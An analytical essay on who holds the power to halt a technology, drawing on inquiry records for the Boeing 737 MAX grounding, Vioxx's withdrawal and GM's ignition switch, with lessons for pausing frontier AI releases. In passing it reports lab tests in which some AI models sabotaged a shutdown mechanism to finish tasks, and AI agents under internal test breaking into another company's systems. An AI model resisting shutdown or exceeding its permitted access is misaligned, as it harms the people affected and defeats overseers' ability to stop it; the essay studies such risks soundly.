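# Who held the power to halt: inquiry evidence from past technology failures and its lessons for pausing frontier AI releases

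## What it means to hold the power to halt

The power to halt a technology is the power to take it out of use, or keep it from release, when it has caused harm or looks likely to. Law and company rules usually give that power to a named office, such as an aviation regulator or a chief executive, but the person or body that stops the technology is often someone else. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had the legal authority to ground the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that had crashed twice within five months, and did so on 13 March 2019. Regulators in China, Australia and Britain had already grounded the aircraft by 12 March, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). EASA's *Boeing 737-8 MAX and 737-9 MAX* (2019), a safety directive from the European Union's aviation agency, took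 effect at 19:00 UTC that day.

Governments and AI companies now face a similar split over the most capable AI models. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) writes about AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. He argues that the actor with authority to stop an AI system may lack the technical means, while the actor best placed to see the danger may have neither the authority nor the means. Older technologies have left a long record of the same problem, and a few defined terms are needed to interpret it.

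### The terms

A *halt* is any act that takes a product, system or model out of use, or keeps it from release, temporarily or permanently. One example is a recall, in which a maker removes or repairs products it has already sold, by its own decision or on a regulator's order. Another is a grounding, in which an aviation regulator bars a type of aircraft from flying. The AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI both halted models in June 2026. Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 from every user, and OpenAI held back GPT 5.6 at the government's request.

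*Formal power to halt* is authority under law, contract or an organisation's rules to order a halt. The FAA had it in 2019 because a federal statute allows the agency's head to issue immediately effective orders in a safety emergency. The agency cited that statute in *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019). A US workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger lacks this power because the Secretary of Labor must ask a federal court to close the plant.

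*Effective power to halt* is the ability to actually stop an activity, with or without formal authority. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, detected and stopped an intrusion into its own systems without knowing where it came from. OpenAI worked out four days later that the intruders were AI agents it had been testing. Hugging Face was able to stop the intrusion without any authority over OpenAI.

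*Blocking power* is the power to refuse an approval that a project needs to go ahead. Boeing could not put the 737 MAX into service until the FAA certified it in March 2017. US federal law gives no agency a comparable power over a new AI model, and Perez points out that a June 2026 executive order on advanced AI expressly declines to authorise one.

A *trigger* is the event or evidence that led directly to a halt. For the two Anthropic models, it was a demonstrated way to bypass their safeguards.

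The *warning interval* is the time from when a documented warning first reaches a holder of formal power until the halt. On 11 December 2018, FAA staff showed one of the agency's review boards an estimate that, without a software fix, the 737 MAX fleet could suffer more than 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA grounded the fleet 92 days later. This interval treats the whole agency as the holder. If the holder is the person at the top, the start date is unknown, because congressional staff never established which senior officials had seen the estimate.

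A *restart condition* is what someone must show before a halted system may run again. Anthropic's models came back in stages, ending on 1 July 2026, after the company trained a filter that blocked the demonstrated bypass. Under the FAA's less specific 2019 order, the ban would last until the agency's head judged it no longer necessary. The FAA later explained that before flights could resume, it had to approve each US airline's revised pilot training and airlines had to do maintenance on parked aircraft.

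### Why formal and effective power separate

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. They attributed the gap between the two to differences in information.

Their model has a superior with the right to choose a project and a subordinate who investigates the options. Both must put in effort to learn what the projects are worth. The superior succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. An informed superior picks the project she likes best. An uninformed one approves whatever an informed subordinate recommends, because overruling him without information could leave her with a worse project. The subordinate therefore makes the decision in effect with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. If the superior is informed 20%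 of the time and the subordinate 90% of the time, he makes 72% of the decisions despite having no formal right to make them.

How much she loses by this depends on how closely their interests agree. Let *B* be her profit from her favourite project and *α*, a number above 0 and up to 1, be the share of *B* she can expect from his favourite. Her expected payoff is then *EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*, minus the cost of finding out. Rubber-stamping is sensible when *α* is near 1, because she loses little by it, but when *α* is near 0 she gives up most of what she wanted. Aghion and Tirole list conditions that shift real authority to subordinates: a superior with too much to oversee, a decision too urgent for her to study, or several superiors who must all agree before anyone can intervene.

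The model is about firms choosing projects, but a regulator that depends on a manufacturer's test data is in much the same position as the superior. One difference matters for halts: when neither side knows anything, no project goes ahead in the model, whereas an airliner or a drug already on the market stays in use. Ignorance therefore favours caution when a regulator can block a product before release, and continued use when it can only halt the product afterwards.

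The better-informed side may also withhold information. Aghion and Tirole show that a subordinate whose aims differ sharply from his superior's may tell her less when she has the final say, since she might use what he tells her against him. A manufacturer could easily reason the same way about its regulator.

### Five questions for every case

Anyone comparing halts across aircraft, benefits systems and AI models needs to put the same questions to each.

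1. Who could formally order a halt? The answer should be an office and the law, contract or rule behind it.
2. Who knew enough to order one? These are often engineers or front-line staff, several levels below the office with the authority.
3. Who tried? This takes in people with no authority at all, such as whistleblowers, claimants and reporters.
4. Who or what brought the halt about? It may have been the formal holder, a foreign regulator, a court, or some piece of evidence that left the holder no choice.
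5. How long did it take? The warning interval is the measure, where the documents allow one.

Perez asks four questions about any arrangement for stopping a system: what can technically be stopped, who may stop it, what evidence justifies stopping it, and whose knowledge counts. These are for designing a stop, while the five questions above are for reconstructing one. The question of whether a system can technically be stopped arises with AI but hardly with an airliner, which lands within hours anyway.

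### How the answers come apart

Sometimes nobody holds the power to halt. Perez examined a large set of recorded AI incidents and found that the usual gap with deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores was that someone had a practical way to intervene but no one had clear authority to use it.

In other cases, someone has the power to halt but has not been told so. California addressed this problem in its refinery rules after a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond. Employers must now guarantee every employee the authority to recommend a shutdown on safety grounds, and guarantee the qualified operator in charge of the unit the authority to order one. A worker who notices a hazard is therefore one step away from someone who can act on it.

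Someone who has the power to halt and knows of the danger may still do nothing. Pilots must abandon a landing when the approach is unstable, but by one estimate that Perez cites, they do so in about 3% of such cases. Everyone near an escalator has both the authority and the means to stop it. In February 2026, a man fell and became trapped at the foot of an escalator in a transit station near Boston. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and nobody pressed the marked stop button. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders about the buttons, and when the same escalator caught a second person in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Little can be concluded from two events, but the escalator, the button and everyone's right to press it were the same both times.

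Someone with the power to halt may hesitate because they are weighing the harm that halting could cause, not because they lack nerve. Cutting the power to a chemical plant in mid-reaction, for example, can cause the release that the operators want to prevent, which is why US law requires a court-ordered shutdown to proceed "in a safe and orderly manner".

Finally, an order to halt may stop more or less than it specifies. The June 2026 directive to Anthropic barred only foreign nationals from its two models, but the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone. By contrast, in laboratory tests by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, some AI models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs so they could finish a task. Perez rightly treats such experiments as stylised, and adds that a model's output does nothing until ordinary software carries it out. An operator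 can block that software by revoking a password or closing an account. An AI agent running across several companies' services is harder to stop, because stopping it in one place can leave it working in another.

### What an inquiry report is

Much of the evidence on past halts comes from the reports of inquiries, in which people are appointed to investigate a particular event or failure. The barrister Jason Beer, cited in the Institute for Government's *Public inquiries*, summarises an inquiry's task as establishing what happened, why it happened and who was to blame, and how to prevent it from happening again. Inquiries differ in who commissions them, whether they can force people to testify and what they may decide.

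| Kind of inquiry | Who sets it up | Power to compel witnesses | What it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK statutory inquiry | A minister | Yes | The facts within its terms of reference, and recommendations if the minister asks for them; never liability |
| UK non-statutory inquiry | Usually a minister | No | Much the same, with more freedom over procedure |
| Australian royal commission | The Governor-General, on the government's advice | Yes | The matters in its founding document, usually with recommendations |
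| US congressional investigation | A committee of Congress | Yes, by subpoena | Whatever the committee chooses to examine |
| Dutch parliamentary inquiry | Parliament | Yes | The facts, as a basis for parliament's own judgement of ministers |
| Anti-corruption commission | A standing body under statute | Usually | Whether particular officials acted corruptly |
| Company-paid investigation | The company's board | No, though staff may risk their jobs by refusing | The questions the board puts to the lawyers it hires |

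The power to compel evidence is old and worth having. Australia's *Royal Commissions Act 1902* allowed a commission's chairman to "summon any person" to give evidence and produce documents. Britain's inquiry into the Post Office's faulty Horizon accounting system began without statutory powers, but the government later converted it into a statutory inquiry.

Whoever commissions an inquiry can strongly influence what it finds. Under the UK Parliament's *Inquiries Act 2005*, the minister writes the terms of reference, may amend them, and may suspend the inquiry or end it early after consulting the chair. The panel can use its powers only within those terms, so if they don't cover who could have stopped a system, the inquiry may never answer that question. Congressional reports are more open to charges of partisanship. The House committee's Democratic staff wrote the 737 MAX report, and Airline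 Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reported the Republican members' complaint that it was "partisan". The staff drew on an estimated 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews, and they published many of the documents, so a reader who distrusts the report's language can still rely on its dates.

Under the Inquiries Act 2005, UK inquiry panels may not rule on anyone's civil or criminal liability. But they need not hold back findings because readers might infer liability from them, so they can name an official who had the power to halt and did not use it. Courts do decide liability, and their records include sworn testimony and internal documents, but mostly on the points the parties disputed.

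Inquiries are also slow. Completed UK inquiries launched since 1990 took just over three years on average, and the statutory ones took twice as long as the rest. Part of the delay comes from sending warning letters to the people a report will criticise and considering their replies, so the criticisms that remain have been weighed against those replies.

Inquiry evidence as a whole is biased towards late halts, and no single report can correct this. A UK minister may set up a statutory inquiry only where events have caused, or could cause, public concern. Halting a product early, with nothing going wrong, seldom causes such concern and so seldom leads to a report. Inquiries are therefore good evidence of how a power to halt fails, but not of how often it does.

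### Releasing a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Training one produces its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and releasing it means letting people outside the company use it. With *hosted access*, the weights stay on computers the developer controls, and users send requests through a website, an app or another company's software. The developer can filter those requests, choose its customers, or cut everyone off. In June 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model on two sets of terms. Claude Fable 5 went to the public, with filters that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. Because Anthropic controlled access to both, it could withdraw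 both. But cutting off access does not undo what an AI agent has already done, and tasks it has scheduled or instructions it has sent may still be carried out.

With *published weights*, the developer posts the numbers that make up the model for anyone to download. People can then run the model on their own machines, alter it, and remove its safeguards. The developer can delete the original file but cannot reach the copies. A carmaker can write to registered owners to recall their cars, but there is no such register of people who have downloaded a model. The decisions that matter therefore come before release, and they belong to the developer unless an outside body has the power to block the release.

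A model can also do harm before it is released. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test, so a power to pause releases would not have covered them.

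## A congressional investigation: the Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air flight 610, a 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018 with 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, another MAX, crashed on 10 March 2019 with 157 people on board. In the 132 days between the crashes, the FAA learned that flight-control software had contributed to the first, estimated how many more crashes it might cause, and let the fleet keep flying. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure obtained enough emails, forms and interviews to follow those months almost week by week.

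### The software and who approved it

Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had, which made the aircraft unstable in certain critical situations. To compensate, Boeing's engineers wrote the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS switched on when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted and the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, passed a threshold.

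MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor, so a single faulty reading could activate it in normal flight. Pilots could reverse it with a switch, but it could start again five seconds later and push the nose down for up to ten seconds more. The Lion Air crew countered it more than 20 times. Few MAX pilots knew MCAS existed, because Boeing had asked the FAA in March 2016 for permission to remove it from the flight manual, and the FAA had agreed.

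Under Organization Designation Authorization, the FAA lets a manufacturer's employees do certification work on its behalf. In written answers printed with the U.S. House of Representatives' December 2019 hearing on the MAX, the FAA said it delegated about 94% of analysis and testing across all aircraft. It added that much of this was routine work on things like seats and galleys, and that it kept the key decisions for itself. MCAS was not routine, and the FAA at first reserved the right to review it. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, as reported by Insurance Journal (2020), the FAA handed final approval back to Boeing late in the process, and FAA engineers examined MCAS in detail only after the Lion Air crash.

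The FAA had the power to block the MAX, but Boeing employees exercised that power for the part that failed. When Boeing surveyed those employees in November 2016, 39% said they had experienced undue pressure from colleagues or managers. Boeing also knew, and the FAA did not, that one of the company's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator in late 2012 and had called the outcome "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that a pilot will react within four seconds. Boeing noted the result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but told the committee it could find no record of having shared it with the FAA. Aghion and Tirole's model predicts this kind of trouble when the better-informed side has reason to withhold information.

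### After the first crash

Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on 6 November 2018, and the FAA issued an emergency directive, a binding order to operators, the next day. Both told crews how to respond if the stabiliser began moving by itself, but neither mentioned MCAS. FAA officials had deleted the name from their draft, and the agency's head, Stephen Dickson, later said that an unfamiliar name might have confused pilots in an emergency. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the committee that the directive gave pilots a long list of symptoms without explaining the cause.

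Boeing described MCAS to airlines on 10 November, after many had asked. On 27 November, its officials met the American Airlines pilots' union and predicted a software fix in "maybe six weeks-ish". They did not mention the ten-second test, and may not have known about it.

Boeing and the FAA each reviewed how the MAX had won approval. On 17 December, Boeing admitted to the FAA that it had not repeated a key failure analysis after changing MCAS during flight testing, but concluded that it had broken no rule. FAA staff had drafted their review by 8 February 2019 and also found no breach. Both sets of reviewers assessed whether Boeing had complied with the regulations. An aircraft can comply and still be dangerous, so neither review gave anyone a reason to order a halt. Six days after the FAA draft, the agency's safety chief, Ali Bahrami, briefed the committee's chairman and the chairman of its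 aviation subcommittee, who heard the Lion Air crash described as a "one-off".

### The FAA's risk calculation

Meanwhile, FAA staff had applied the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM), which estimates how many accidents and deaths a known fault will cause if nobody corrects it. They prepared the MAX calculation on 3 December 2018. In simplified form, with flying measured in aircraft-years, it works like this:

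- crashes = aircraft × years in service × false MCAS activations per aircraft-year × share of crews who fail to recover
- deaths = crashes × people on board × 1.05

The staff put the future fleet at 4,800 aircraft and its life at 30 years. They assumed that one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly, that everyone on board would die in a crash, and that five people on the ground would die for every 100 on board, a multiplier of 1.05. They also assumed that the November directive stayed in force and that Boeing never changed the software. On these assumptions, they estimated more than 15 fatal crashes and more than 2,900 deaths over the fleet's life, or about one crash every two years.

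A fleet of 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years adds up to 144,000 aircraft-years, so 15 crashes means one for every 9,600 aircraft-years. If only one crew in 100 fails, 15 crashes imply about 1,500 false activations, or one for every 96 aircraft-years. The 2,900 deaths average about 193 per crash, roughly 184 of them on board, which is close to the number on the Lion Air flight.

The weakest input is the judgement that one crew in 100 would fail. The estimated number of crashes rises in proportion to this rate, so if one crew in ten failed, the same calculation would give 150 crashes. The committee's staff called the assumption a gross overestimate of pilots' abilities and pointed to the Boeing test pilot. One pilot in one simulator session cannot establish a rate, but other evidence also casts doubt on the assumption. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US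 accidents, found in 2019 that Boeing's four-second assumption had not allowed for several alarms going off at once. *U.S. engineers recommended grounding Boeing 737 MAX soon after second crash* reports that the inspector general later found that the FAA lacked measured data on how pilots react to abnormal situations, so it had little means of testing the one-in-100 figure.

The 30-year total also overstates the risk the FAA thought it was accepting, because the agency expected a fix by July 2019. If 400 aircraft flew for the eight months until then, they would accumulate 267 aircraft-years. At one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years, the chance of another MAX crash before the fix would be about 3%. The FAA's inputs would imply a somewhat higher figure if the fleet took years to reach full size, because the same 15 crashes would be spread over less flying. An official who trusted the inputs might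 have thought this risk tolerable for a few months, although 3% is a large chance of killing nearly 200 people.

Between the November directive and the second crash, the fleet grew from about 240 aircraft to 387 and flew for roughly 105 aircraft-years. With those inputs, the same calculation gives about a 1% chance of a crash in that time. The second crash could have been very bad luck, but more likely crews recovered far less often than 99 times in 100, or sensors failed more often than the staff supposed.

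The staff presented their estimate to the Corrective Action Review Board of the FAA's Seattle certification office. House staff date the presentation to 11 December 2018, but the FAA's written answers to the U.S. House of Representatives give three dates, 28 November and 12 December 2018 and 6 February 2019. The warning interval is 92 days from the House date and 105 days from the FAA's earliest date. The form for the board recorded that Boeing classed the problem as a safety issue.

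House staff tried to find out which senior officials had seen the estimate. Bahrami told them that he knew the method but was "not familiar with the details" of this calculation. When the committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, asked for the name of everyone who had received the estimate before the second crash, the FAA replied that the staff who prepared it had already given interviews.

Ignorance of the mechanism can't fully explain why the FAA let the fleet keep flying after the Lion Air crash. Dickson told the December 2019 hearing that the agency had not really known the root cause, but his written answers said it knew after the crash that a faulty sensor had led MCAS to push the nose down. The FAA's written defence is more persuasive. It said that the agency had acted at once with the emergency directive and had already decided to require a redesign, and that TARAM was only one aid to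 judgement. Bahrami said much the same in his interview, adding that pilots "are part of the system". Because an emergency directive is a response to an unsafe condition, the FAA had accepted that the aircraft was unsafe and chose to instruct pilots rather than halt flights.

The agency still relies on this kind of stopgap. An engine safety device on the MAX can let smoke into the cockpit, and the inspector general has urged the FAA to warn pilots about it while a permanent fix is pending. Boeing continues to deliver the aircraft, according to AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue*.

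### Who could have stopped the flights

| Who | What they could do | What they knew before the second crash | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing | Stop deliveries, or advise airlines to park the aircraft | The whole design history, including the ten-second test | Delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between the crashes |
| FAA | Ground the MAX for US airlines and in US territory | The role of MCAS, and its own staff's risk estimate | Issued the November directive, then grounded the MAX on 13 March |
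| Airlines (59 worldwide) | Park their own aircraft | That MCAS existed, from 10 November | Several parked their aircraft by 12 March |
| Foreign regulators | Ground the MAX in their own countries | The November directive, and press reports about MCAS | Many grounded the MAX on 11 and 12 March |

None of them used that power in the 132 days between the crashes, though each had some reason to leave the decision to someone else. Regulators abroad usually rely on the judgement of the country that certified an aircraft, airlines relied on the regulators, and the FAA relied on Boeing for data.

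In 2018, before the first crash, Edward Pierson, a senior manager at Boeing's 737 MAX factory in Renton, near Seattle, warned that an overworked production line was making mistakes and recommended shutting it down. He took his concerns to the head of the 737 programme, and eventually to the chief executive and the board. Boeing did not slow the line until April 2019, and stopped it in January 2020 because it had about 400 undelivered aircraft in storage. Pierson's experience shows how little effect a senior manager can have without the authority to stop work. It is not evidence that a shutdown would have prevented the crashes, since he said he knew of no production fault that had contributed to either one.

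### Three days in March

China's regulator was the first to ground the MAX, on 11 March. The same day, the FAA told other countries that it had no data on which to draw conclusions or take action. By the end of 12 March, Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Ireland, Malaysia, Mongolia, Oman and Singapore had also grounded the aircraft, and the European agency's order grounding it across the bloc was in force. Airlines in Brazil, India, Norway, South Korea and other countries had parked theirs. At 6:10 that evening, the FAA's acting head, Dan Elwell, said that the agency's review had found "no basis to order grounding the aircraft".

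Bahrami told the committee's staff that Boeing asked for an urgent call the next morning. On the call, Boeing's staff overlaid the flight paths of the two aircraft and showed that they matched. They also reported that investigators in Ethiopia had found a flap actuator, the part that moves the wing flaps, in the retracted position. MCAS works only with the flaps up. Bahrami walked to Elwell's office and told him, "we need to ground the fleet". The FAA announced the order at 3 p.m., citing the evidence from the crash site and newly refined satellite data.

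The immediate trigger was therefore evidence the manufacturer brought to the regulator. By then dozens of airlines and regulators had grounded the aircraft, and Bahrami's account does not show how much this influenced the decision.

The inspector general found in 2023 that some FAA engineers had suggested grounding the MAX because the two crashes looked alike, but that officials in Washington and Seattle chose to wait for more detailed data. Airliner Watch (2023) reported that one engineer estimated in a draft analysis that the risk of a fatal accident was 13 times the FAA's standard. The engineer lacked the detailed flight data to finish the draft, so it never went to managers for review.

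AP (2023) reported these findings as top officials overruling the engineers, while AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* described a delay to obtain and interpret data. In either case, the people with the analysis lacked the authority to act on it. CNN (2023) reported the inspector general's view that the FAA's wait for data "aligned with its typical processes", and that those processes were outdated. FAA officials were frustrated that foreign regulators were grounding the MAX before they had data linking the accidents.

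The regulators disagreed over the burden of proof. The FAA wanted evidence that the 737 MAX was dangerous before it would order a halt. Chinese and European regulators had no better data, but they considered two similar crashes of a new aircraft enough reason to ground it until someone showed it was safe.

### Back into service

The MAX was grounded in the United States for 20 months, until November 2020. In September 2019, Elwell was still calling the FAA's certification processes "well-established, thorough" in testimony to the House (Elwell, 2019, in *FAA Aviation Certification*). For the MAX's return, however, the FAA delegated none of the review of the new software to Boeing and took back the job of issuing a certificate to each grounded or newly built aircraft.

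Boeing first rewrote the software so that bad sensor data could no longer make MCAS push the nose down. Testing then turned up faults unrelated to the crashes. In January 2020, the flight computers on a test aircraft failed to start with the new software installed, although simulators had shown no such problem. In April, Boeing said it had to correct two more faults, one of which could have caused a runaway stabiliser even without MCAS. Engineers also found wires running too close together in about a dozen places. Boeing asked to leave them as they were, and the FAA refused. Inspectors found debris such as rags and tools in the fuel tanks and other interior spaces of about half of the roughly 400 undelivered aircraft.

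The last stage was a conditional return to service. In August 2020, the FAA published a draft directive listing the changes every MAX would need and gave the public 45 days to comment. A joint board of regulators from several countries was to assess pilot training. Dickson had pledged to fly the aircraft himself before clearing it (AINonline, *737 Max Certification Process Will Run into 2020*, 2019). Each US airline could then resume flights once it met the FAA's conditions on training and maintenance.

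This process is in many ways a good model for restarting a halted technology. The regulator named the defects, checked the repairs itself and invited comment before letting the aircraft fly again. But it took far longer than forecast. The estimate was "six weeks-ish" in November 2018, then the target became April 2019, and the work finally took about two years. Much of the extra time was spent on faults that nobody had been looking for while the aircraft were flying.

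The grounding did not end the FAA's dependence on Boeing. A Senate Commerce Committee report found that, during the retesting, Boeing improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots react to an MCAS failure. FAA staff had guessed at that reaction time in December 2018. A condition for restarting is less reliable when the people who test whether it has been met are not independent of the company.

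### Two faster groundings

The FAA has grounded other Boeing aircraft much more quickly. On 7 January 2013, a lithium battery caught fire in a 787 Dreamliner parked at Boston, and the FAA announced a review of the design. On 16 January, a battery failed on another 787 in flight over Japan, and the FAA grounded the US fleet of six the same day. On 5 January 2024, a door plug, the panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 in flight, but nobody died. The FAA grounded about 170 aircraft of the same design the next day.

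The FAA grounded the 787 without knowing why its batteries had failed. The NTSB finished its investigation only in November 2014, long after the aircraft had returned to service with a redesigned battery. So the FAA can order a halt before it knows the root cause, which weakens Dickson's explanation for the delay in 2018.

A better explanation is that nobody could blame the crew in the battery and door-plug cases. A burnt battery or a hole in the fuselage is plain to see once an aircraft has landed, and pilots cannot repair either by following a checklist. After the Lion Air crash, officials could instead argue that a well-trained crew would have recovered, which gave them an alternative to grounding. The cost and likely length of a halt may also have mattered. Parking six aircraft was a small step, and it was clear that the door-plug aircraft could fly again once their panels and fittings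 had been inspected and, where necessary, repaired. Grounding the MAX in December 2018 would have stopped a much larger fleet, which Boeing was expanding every week, until Boeing finished a redesign.

By 2024, the FAA had also been through the MAX inquiries and had told the inspector general that it was updating its guidelines for grounding aircraft. Three cases are too few to separate these influences. In 2013 the agency also waited for a second incident, but that one came nine days after the first and killed no one.

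### What one party's staff can establish

The Democratic staff's report often reads like a prosecutor's case, and in one heading the staff accuse the FAA of "gambling with the public's safety". But the House printed the FAA's risk form and Boeing's December 2018 presentation in its hearing records, so anyone can check the staff's summary against them. The accusation of gambling is a judgement about officials' state of mind, and the evidence for it is thin. The inspector general, who answers to neither party, found that the FAA had followed its usual process after the crashes. That finding puts more of the blame on the process and less on the people than the staff's report does.

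Gaps in memory and access to records also limited the staff's investigation. Bahrami did not recall speaking to Boeing about the MAX between the two crashes. Boeing's emails show that one of its vice-presidents asked to speak with him about Lion Air and that they scheduled a call for 25 January 2019. The committee could not establish whether they spoke. The FAA let committee staff read the draft MCAS review on a screen but would not give them a copy, and it did not hand over its internal messages about the risk estimate.

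Boeing mainly replied that it had relied on "well-accepted, industry-wide assumptions" about pilots, which "proved not to be accurate in these accidents". The committee's staff answered that Boeing's own 2012 test had already cast doubt on those assumptions. Boeing also listed reforms, including a permanent safety committee of its board and a rule that its engineers report to the chief engineer. Dickson maintained that the crashes did not discredit the certification system (Kerley, Kaji and Vann, 2019, *FAA chief tells lawmakers aircraft certification system 'is not broken'*). The FAA has since accepted the inspector general's recommendations on assessing risk after an accident.

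Complaints about withheld evidence came from both parties. The Senate Commerce Committee's investigation, led by Republican chairman Roger Wicker, reported that Transportation Department lawyers had failed to produce documents he requested, and that senior FAA leaders may have obstructed the inspector general's review of the crashes.

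## Investigations paid for by the company: Vioxx, GM's ignition switch and Cruise

Congress subpoenaed its evidence on Boeing, but companies often hire their own lawyers to investigate and choose whether to publish the findings. Merck commissioned such an investigation after withdrawing the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, as did General Motors (GM) after recalling cars with a faulty ignition switch in 2014, and Cruise, GM's driverless-taxi subsidiary, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street in 2023. Each company had held the first power to halt, since it could withdraw its product without anyone's permission, so the lawyers were investigating how their own client had used that power.

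### Vioxx and the trial monitors

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could block the sale of Vioxx until it approved the drug on 20 May 1999. After that, it had few powers it could use quickly. It could withdraw its approval, but only after giving Merck notice and a chance for a hearing. The Secretary of Health and Human Services could suspend a drug at once as an imminent hazard, but Secretaries had used that power only once, against the diabetes drug phenformin in 1977. The FDA also had to negotiate with Merck over any new warning on the label, and in most cases it could not order a company to run a new trial of a drug already on sale.

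The first strong warning came from Merck's own research. In March 2000 the company had the results of VIGOR, a trial in which about 8,000 arthritis patients took either Vioxx or an older painkiller, naproxen. Patients on Vioxx had fewer serious stomach problems but at least four times as many heart attacks. Because VIGOR had no placebo group, the results could mean either that Vioxx was damaging hearts or that naproxen was protecting them. Merck favored the second explanation, which let people accept the figures and leave Vioxx in use, much as blaming pilot error did with the 737 MAX.

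The FDA's outside advisers discussed the heart risk in February 2001, and a medical journal article raised it again that August. Merck told its sales force to show doctors a "Cardiovascular Card", which made Vioxx look 8 to 11 times safer than other anti-inflammatory drugs and left out VIGOR. The FDA and Merck did not agree on new label wording until April 2002, two years after VIGOR's results.

A committee with no formal power over the drug finally brought about the halt. Large trials usually have a data safety monitoring board, a small group of outside doctors and statisticians who can find out which patients are taking the real drug while the trial runs. The patients, their doctors and the sponsoring company do not know. The board reviews the results at intervals and advises the company to continue, change or stop the trial. It can only advise, and its concern is the people in the trial,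 not everyone who takes the drug. Having a board does not guarantee an early stop. VIGOR's board let the trial finish although heart problems were mounting in the Vioxx group.

In 2004 another board was monitoring APPROVe, a trial of whether Vioxx could stop polyps from growing back in the bowel. About 2,600 patients took either Vioxx or a placebo, which ruled out the naproxen explanation. In the published results, 46 patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, strokes or other clotting events, against 26 on the placebo. Adjusted for time in the trial, the rates were 1.50 and 0.78 events a year per 100 patients, or about one extra event for every 140 people who took Vioxx for a year. In September the board advised Merck to stop the treatment. Merck withdrew Vioxx from sale on 30 September, about a week after it learned of the advice.

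Merck went further than the monitors had asked. It said at the time that it could have kept Vioxx on sale with a stronger label. The FDA might have allowed that, since its advisers voted 17 to 15 in February 2005 in favour of letting Vioxx return. But after the board's advice, Merck could no longer claim to be uncertain. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the monitors had real authority because they had information that Merck had agreed not to look at while the trial ran. They were also not responsible for the drug's sales, which were $2.5 billion a year.

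Congress responded with the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007. It let the FDA order safety trials of drugs already on sale, order changes to their labels, restrict how doctors and pharmacies supply them, and fine companies that refuse. It did not add a power to recall drugs. The Act mostly strengthened the FDA's ability to learn about a drug's risks and warn of them, which suits the Vioxx case, where the evidence missing for four years was a large trial against a placebo.

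### The Martin Report

Merck's board set up a special committee of outside directors in November 2004, when shareholders were suing and federal agencies were investigating. The committee hired John Martin, a former federal judge at the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton. *In re Vioxx Products Liability Litigation* (2007), a ruling by the judge handling the Vioxx lawsuits in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, gives the best account of how he worked. Martin had 14 lawyers, six assistants, access to Merck's staff and millions of pages of documents. His investigation took 20 months and cost Merck about $22 million.

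He concluded that senior managers had acted with integrity. Pharmaceutical Executive observed that the criticism in his 1,700-page report fell on the sales team. William Bowen, the committee's chairman, told the Los Angeles Times (*Merck-Funded Study Backs It on Vioxx Issue*) that he had wanted to know whether senior people had "knowingly put people at risk". Managers who sincerely believed the naproxen theory could have left a dangerous drug on sale for four and a half years without knowingly doing so, so Martin's conclusion does not settle whether Merck should have stopped sooner.

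Critics doubted that Merck's own lawyers could have reached a different conclusion. Jay Gould, a securities lawyer with no part in the litigation, told the same newspaper that lawyers in Martin's position are "not paid to be impartial". Martin accepted that cynics might call the report a whitewash and pointed to its length as evidence of independence, according to Claims Journal (2006). Length is weak evidence of independence, and Bowen made the better argument that Martin had produced unfavourable findings in an earlier corporate investigation.

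Patients suing Merck asked the court for Martin's drafts and interview notes. They argued that the report was publicity, since Merck had released it less than a week before one of their trials and Debevoise had hired public relations firms. Merck replied that the report's main purpose was to prepare the company for lawsuits and government investigations. The judge agreed and therefore ruled the drafts and notes confidential, so readers cannot check Martin's conclusions against what witnesses told him.

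### GM's ignition switch

In several of GM's small cars, including the Chevrolet Cobalt and Saturn Ion, the ignition switch turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a bump from the driver's knee could move it out of the "run" position. The engine then cut out, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the air bags could fail to inflate in a crash.

GM's engineers found the ignition switch fault in a pre-production Ion in 2001 and again in the Cobalt before its launch, according to The Truth About Cars' *Too Big To Fail, Too Confused To Operate* (2014), a review of 619 pages of GM's engineering records. GM opened a file on the Cobalt problem in November 2004. On 28 February 2005 it sent dealers, but not owners, a notice advising that customers remove unnecessary items from their key rings. The next day engineers gave a committee two possible "Best Solutions", neither of which changed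 the switch, according to the slides examined in *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014). GM had hired Anton Valukas, a lawyer and former federal prosecutor, to investigate.

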